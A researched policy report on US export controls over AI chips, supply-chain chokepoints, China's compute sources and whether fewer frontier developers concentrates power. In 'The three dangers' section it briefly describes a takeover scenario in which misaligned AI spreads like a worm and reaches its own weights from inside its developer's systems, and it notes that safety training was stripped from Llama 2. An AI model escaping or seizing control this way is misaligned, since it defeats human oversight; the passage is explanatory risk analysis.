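# Chip controls that keep frontier AI developers few, and the risk of concentrated power

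## How control over chips limits who can build frontier AI

Developers build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, on specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Some steps in the supply chain for these AI chips have a single supplier. Whoever controls such a step, called a chokepoint, can deny the product to others. Since October 2022 the US government has used chokepoints to keep the chips most useful for AI from Chinese buyers. It does this through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods go to certain countries, buyers or uses. If the controls work, fewer states and companies can build frontier AI, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about whether that makes the world safer. A smaller group of developers is easier to coordinate and monitor, but its members also face fewer checks on their power.

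### What an AI chip does

Current AI models are neural networks, large sets of numbers called parameters or weights. Training searches for good values for these weights. Chips pass data through the network, measure how far the output is from the target, adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process. Almost all of this arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip performs thousands of multiplications at once. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the computing circuits in the same package, supplies the circuits with data. Running the finished model for users, called inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic but doesn't change the weights.

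Chips matter to governments because training a frontier model takes so many of them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full argument for governing AI through compute, the computing power available for training and running it. They estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and they assume that an H100 chip reaches 30% of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the training would take one chip about 2,100 years and a cluster of 20,000 chips about 39 days.

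A single copy of a trained model may run on a few dozen chips, but serving millions of users takes far more. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its AI workload. An actor with many chips can therefore both train a better model and run more copies of it. The gains from training have been predictable enough for developers to plan around, because a model's average error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, though particular skills can still appear unpredictably. Developers responded by doubling the compute used to train notable models roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years.

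### Why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or weights

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Governments can detect it, because a 20,000-chip cluster draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in a building that needs permits, cooling and a large grid connection. They can withhold it, because chips are physical objects and whoever holds them can cut off any user. They can also measure it in chips and operations per second, while talent has no comparable unit.

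Data and algorithms are harder to control than chips, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A trained model's weights can be copied too. Once a developer publishes them or a thief steals them, export rules cannot recover them, and running the model takes far less compute than training it did. Researchers with $200 and one graphics processor removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had released. Chip controls therefore affect who can train a frontier model or run one at scale, but they do little to limit small users of a model whose weights have already been published or stolen.

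An owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images do not show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers. For agreements between states that distrust each other, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore favours tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards, which is practical only because so few factories make them.

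### The supply chain and its chokepoints

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the squares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for each layer of the AI industry, and the table converts them into equivalent numbers of equal-sized suppliers. The figure for chip design is the least certain because it relies on analysts' estimates.

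| Step | Dominant suppliers | Equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers | Government with direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, sole maker of the most advanced kind | 1 | Netherlands |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced packaging | 1.2 (packaging) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with the whole market | 2.4 | South Korea; United States for Micron |
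| Chip design | Nvidia, with about 86% of AI chips | 1.3 | United States |
| Data centers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with 63% of cloud services | 7.1 | The host country; United States for the three companies |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think chipmakers could get similar results without EUV, but far less efficiently. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports since 2023. AP's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand* links this policy to the American aim of limiting China's access.

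The extent of Dutch control over that authority is now in dispute. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would push allies to match American rules on chipmaking equipment or face US restrictions, and would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Five months earlier, the same minister had signed the country up to Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip supply chains, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

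TSMC makes logic circuits to other companies' designs and then joins them to memory, a step called packaging. A leading plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that a newcomer would also lack the know-how to get enough working chips out of it. The main bottleneck in the supply chain has changed over time, however. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could still get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. They could not do the same for packaging, where they took nearly all of TSMC's output around the start of 2025, or for memory, where they took nearly all the supply by the end of that year.

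US export controls on memory also affect companies outside the United States. Samsung, a South Korean firm, shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, worth about $1.4 billion. New US controls then all but closed that market, Epoch AI reports. The ranking among the three HBM suppliers can change quickly, though this doesn't add a fourth. SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33%, but the investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

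The supply chain ends at data centers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that around 140 data centers worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Most AI developers own no data centers that large and rent their compute from a cloud company.

China also controls chokepoints further up the supply chain. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu explains why such a cheap input matters. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about θ percent. For gallium in a chip, θ is close to zero, so even a much higher price would barely affect the chip's cost. But without any gallium, the manufacturer can't make the chip at all. A chokepoint gives a country power because it can refuse to supply the input, and chip export controls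 work the same way.

This leverage lasts only while chip manufacturing stays concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks export controls as the hardware measure governments have carried furthest in practice, and notes that they would weaken if manufacturing spread. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose proposed treaty relies on the same chokepoints, concedes that China's emerging supply chain already produces notable AI chips. Export controls give China a stronger reason to develop that supply chain.

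### Three meanings of "few"

"Few" can refer to states that have frontier AI within their borders, owners of the chips, or developers who train the models, and these three counts differ widely. In the data that Akimitsu uses for 2025, frontier models are about as spread out across developers as they would be across 20 equal-sized organisations. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which is equivalent to roughly two and a half equal-sized countries. A list of 164 models in one year must include many that trail the best, so the number of developers at the very top is surely smaller than 20. The count for chip owners probably falls between those for countries and developers, if chip ownership resembles the cloud market, which is about as concentrated as a market of seven equal-sized firms.

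A control can lower one of these counts without changing the others, so the claim that chip controls concentrate AI is unclear unless it specifies the count. An effective export ban reduces the number of AI states but takes no chips away from American developers. A rule that only licensed companies may carry out the largest training runs would reduce the number of developers, perhaps sharply, but not the number of AI states. If two cloud companies merged, there would be one fewer owner but the same number of tenants. A joint international project, an option that Sastry and colleagues discuss, could leave a single developer with a dozen governments in charge of it.

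### The three dangers

In a fast takeover scenario, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) gains capability quickly and takes control before people can respond. Sastry and colleagues describe how this might begin with a model that spreads through networks like a computer worm. They note that this could happen before any public release, since a model running inside its developer's systems may be able to reach its own weights more easily.

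Power concentration is a scenario in which a few people use AI they control to escape checks by voters, courts, rivals or other states. This can happen even if the AI works exactly as its owners wish. Rulers have usually depended on soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could take over part of their work, most obviously mass surveillance.

The third danger is war or reckless racing in a multipolar world, where several independent states or firms have AI of similar capability. Each may cut short its safety testing for fear that a competitor will finish first. A state might also attack a rival before the rival's AI makes it too strong to attack. Either could lead to disaster even if nobody wants it.

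### Concentrated power as a risk of the controls themselves

Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. They observe that control over computing in general is still fairly widely spread, and that central authority over the large clusters would change that for a resource of growing political importance. An intruder could hijack a remote off switch. Companies might capture the regulator and use it against their competitors, and many governments have used central control to suppress dissent. Heim, Anderljung and two other co-authors call the approach a "double-edged sword" in a shorter account, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. They add that some suspicion of the longer paper is healthy, because several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

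The paper proposes five safeguards. First, the rules should exclude consumer hardware and non-AI chips. Data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a narrow rule would not affect most people's computing. Second, regulators should use methods that protect privacy, ideally a check that reveals only whether a computation complied. Third, they should reserve controls on compute for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. Fourth, they should review thresholds and lists of controlled goods at least once a year. Fifth, the law should limit what regulators may demand and from whom, with those limits backed by judicial review, whistleblower protection, inspectors general and public reports.

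These measures would help most against a regulator who pries or overreaches, and they depend on the government obeying its courts. They would help much less against a company or state that lawfully ends up with most of the compute. Multiparty control, which the paper lists under enforcement, is more relevant to that case. Under it, a very large training run could start only after several parties had given cryptographic approval. The number of developers could then stay small while others held a veto over what they train. Nuclear weapons have locks that work on a similar principle, but Heim and colleagues describe the idea as speculative for AI chips.

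## What US export rules restrict and whom they exempt

US export law has no counterpart to the multiparty veto that Sastry and colleagues describe. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules on AI chips and decides who gets a licence. Commerce also has sole responsibility for investigating violations, according to a decision on one of these rules by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

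### How a chip control works

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so its TPP is about the same at either length. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The main control starts at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower threshold for chips that have a lot of computing power for their area.

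Whether such a chip needs a licence depends on where it is going. The main list of destinations is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau have needed a licence wherever they operate, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), BIS confirmed this in May 2026 after changes to other rules had left it in doubt.

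The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Few buyers will get a licence under a "presumption of denial", while case-by-case review may allow sales on conditions. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the threshold or the list of countries.

The rules also cover goods made abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and they can reach a buyer in a third country without entering the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over such chips under its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods produced with certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS widened the rule in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*. For AI chips, the rule applies to shipments to any country.

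### From the first controls to H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, together with controls on chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. The original chip threshold depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia lowered that speed and sold the modified chips, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test and brought those chips under control.

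In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended license requirements to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and its close allies were in the top tier, and D:5 countries and Macau were in the bottom one. Each country in the middle tier had a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie equates to about 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's quota through an agreement with the US government. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, covering the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

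Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Industry and allied governments had protested against it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to determine whether the press release legally counted as a rule. BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House's regulatory review office in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

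Meanwhile the administration had loosened the controls on China. In a rule of 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of some chips to Chinese buyers. Chips qualify if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory, is below both limits.

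According to Pillsbury, the conditions give American customers priority by capping a supplier's shipments of a product such as the H200 to China and Macau at half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must also test samples from each batch, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

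Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent AI chips that US export rules barred them from buying. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network fell outside those rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a data center in Malaysia could import thousands of H100s and rent them all to a company in Beijing.

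The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It keeps much of BIS's earlier position and regulates the chips used to provide remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The same requirement applies to anyone who later moves the chips to another foreign country or transfers them within one. BIS will review applications case by case.

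Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions that make the control hard to avoid. Sites that share work over a network count as a single data center. The rule covers any foreign-made server containing a controlled chip, however small the American share of its value, although other US export rules often exempt goods with little American content. An owner who imported chips to serve local customers needs a licence before using them to serve Chinese customers. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

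BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shops and social media companies show users, because it considers them a smaller security threat. But a chip that runs a recommender can usually also train a language model, so the exemption relies on data center operators knowing what their tenants run.

The new control does not appear to cover chips inside the United States. The rule's summary refers to overseas data centers, and a sale between two companies in the United States is not ordinarily an export. If so, a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would face fewer restrictions than one renting them in Malaysia.

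### How many chips the threshold allows

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the equivalent number of chips. For the H100, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is about 760. For a chip at the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case sales to China, the number is about 571. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, performs roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. The threshold corresponds to about 333 of these chips, or 42 eight-chip servers. The number of chips a Chinese customer can rent without a licence will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

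These clusters are small for frontier AI. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, 760 H100s would need about 2.8 years to repeat the training of GPT-4. The Diffusion Rule's quota for one middle-tier country was 66 times the new threshold. The new rule should therefore cover any single cluster on which a Chinese company could train a competitive model, and many too small to train one.

The threshold may be less effective against inference than against training. Training requires chips to exchange data constantly, so sites that train a model together would normally count as linked, but copies of a finished model can run separately. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected owners and serve its users from all of them, while every owner stayed below the threshold.

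### American buyers and everyone else

The November rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up with unauthorised users. Buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent company are exempt as long as BIS receives monthly reports, according to The Next Web's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026). The table applies the rules to companies that want chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

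| Headquarters of the buyer's parent company | Before 19 November 2026, in practice | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence | No licence, with reports |
| Malaysia | No licence | Licence |
| Japan or the Netherlands | No licence | Licence |
| China | Licence | Licence |

The last row shows that the controls exclude a rival state, as they have since 2023. The difference between the first row and the two below it is new, and it favours American companies over those of friendly countries. Microsoft can equip a site in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Japanese competitor there must apply for one. Microsoft would need a licence, however, to rent a large amount of that compute to a Chinese company. Japanese and Dutch companies can still buy chips for data centers in their own countries without a new licence.

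BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer has approved status or there is evidence to the contrary. The November rule gives foundries such as TSMC fewer ways to overcome this presumption. The change affects designers in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence, so a start-up in Singapore could find it harder to get its chip made, even if it has no Chinese customers.

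Of the three counts of "few", the rule mainly reduces the number of states with frontier AI. It also gives American owners an advantage in five countries. It doesn't directly limit the number of American developers, since a US start-up may rent as much compute as it can pay for. Foreign developers are also worse off if local data centers can't get chips and the developers have to rent from American companies.

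### How much the US executive decides

The Commerce Secretary can extend the new licence requirement to other countries without Congress's approval, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce can also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or requiring licences for more of their chip purchases. A government that wants data centers therefore has reason to stay on good terms with Washington, even if it isn't on any list today.

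The administration used this freedom in making the rule itself. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on a 2018 law that let it skip the usual public notice and comment before a rule takes effect. The announcement from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce and the Treasury had been at odds over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, diplomacy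 as well as security risk affected when the controls applied.

Over eighteen months, the administration dropped a worldwide rule by press release, made it easier for China to buy the H200 and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips. Congress passed no new law for any of these steps. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, writes that the administration upended a bipartisan consensus for restricting China's access. Some members of Congress responded with a bill to put part of the policy into law.

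### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Trump's policy already forbids these sales, and Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) presents the bill as affirming and extending that policy. The president can drop his own policy at any time, but if the bill became law, lifting the ban before that period ended would take a new act of Congress.

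Senator Jim Banks's office says the bill would write the January rule's controls into law. Those controls allow case-by-case sales to China of the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 2.3 times the H200's TPP, so the bill would keep the chips China can buy from American companies behind Blackwell in quality. The total compute China could buy would depend on the H200 volume cap and the licences BIS granted.

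The bill's supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 the Senate's version was due to include it and two other chip bills, the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, on tracking where chips are, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Banks's website. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

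On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final package. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Bloomberg expected the text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it before the ban becomes law.

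### Objections from Beijing and from industry

The day after BIS released the November rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo also accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's high-tech industries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). These might resemble China's gallium ban. In July, China's embassy in Washington had objected to the three bills in Congress on similar grounds and warned of damage to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

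Guo's complaint about jurisdiction describes the rule accurately. A Malaysian company that rents chips made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer now needs the US government's permission, though no party to the rental is American. Whether that is legitimate depends largely on how serious the security threat is. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its exemption for recommender systems suggests it tried to spare ordinary business.

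For some US officials, the controls are meant to keep advanced AI capability in American hands as well as protect security. In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

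Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the defense bill's chip provisions, which would place new limits on their sales, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Senator Warren replied that corporate profit risked overriding national security. Morrison Foerster advises cloud companies to press BIS on the size of the threshold and on when separate sites count as linked, because the answers could determine whether a company with many small data centers needs a licence.

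The law firm also considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". BIS might now treat some of those rentals as violations, even if the data centers relied on the agency's 2009 position. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

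## How far the controls have held rivals back

After four years of US export controls, China is far behind the United States in AI chips but only a few months behind in AI models. One reason is that Chinese developers have smuggled or rented many of the chips that the US government wanted to keep from them.

### The gap in hardware

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, because the heat a building can shed limits how many chips it can run, and then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the data center has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with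 a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which tracks the Chinese site building by building, projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. That is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Even at the top of the projected range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

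China trails the United States by much more in AI chips than in data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds and the United States has 56, a ratio of a little over two to one. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one.

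Huawei cannot fill the gap soon. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Hudson Institute compares Huawei with all US production and cites a lower figure, 1% to 2%.

Huawei's main constraint is its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls ended those purchases in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips rely on Chinese-made HBM, while half use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

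Chinese companies also use foreign chips, at home and abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the country's sources of computing power.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
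| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion estimate, made by working backwards from the compute China's models would need, gave nearly the same total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second method depends on a guess about what share of China's chips is working at any moment. ChinaTalk notes that changing this guess by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

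### Smuggled chips

Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States has banned, so brokers in China trade them fairly openly. Getting the chips into the country is harder. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found three routes in public records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The third route involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the dispute between Commerce and the Treasury. Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, and it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, hundreds of times the total for the other two routes. The scale of smuggling therefore depends heavily on where Megaspeed's chips went.

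*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) summarizes what investigators and journalists have found about Megaspeed. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

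Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's compute, excluding rented chips. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from allegations in indictments and news reports and corrects for false claims and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of brokers in China by the amount each seems to sell.

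Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged chips in that database. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. If Nvidia has located Megaspeed's chips, the alleged total falls by more than a third, and Epoch AI's model allows for this possibility. The model also assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a rate based partly on those for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

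*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap makes it very hard to believe that only a few million dollars' worth of chips were smuggled, though it doesn't show which chips were in the servers.

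### Rented chips

Chips rented abroad are the largest source of Chinese compute in ChinaTalk's central estimate. They are also the least certain source, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between sites. That delay would hinder a run spread over several countries, but a Beijing developer that trains inside a single Malaysian data center loses little by being far away. US officials evidently took the possibility of such training seriously. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were mapping these rentals in August, after the Beijing developer Moonshot AI released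 its model Kimi K3.

Researchers have since found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The traces alone can't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented.

*Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites an October report in the South China Morning Post that China's remote access to chips would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. BIS's new rule on rented chips came a month after that report, and its effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

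### Licensed sales

Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s to China before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. It had designed the chip to comply with the export rules by cutting arithmetic performance to about 15% of the H200's while keeping the memory fast. ChinaTalk counts these chips as 224,000 H100-equivalents, but considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running models for users. The H100-equivalent count therefore understates what China gained from these sales.

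The US government agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, but these have so far added little to China's computing power, mainly because the Chinese government has not approved large-scale imports. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong without import approval, according to a Reuters report described in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). That stockpile has about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make this year, so approving the imports could change the balance faster than any new factory could.

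Larger sales would matter more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. Sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Blackwell, would lower that ratio to less than four.

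### Distillation

Developers can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on its answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

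Distillation is common, and its legal status is unclear when a developer does it without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competitors. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that unauthorized distillation might not violate US law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage.

The importance of distillation is also disputed. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chip controls can't stop distillation, because the copier needs only access to the model. But a developer can't distil a model it can't query. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations in 2026, Lohn observed that China would have to steal the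 model to find out what it could do.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

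In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as equal to the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rate the G7 group as dominant in chips and cloud services. Comparing only public models somewhat overstates China's position, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the gap could grow to nine months as the US government tightens controls and American companies resist distillation. Even so, several Chinese developers remain near the frontier despite the controls.

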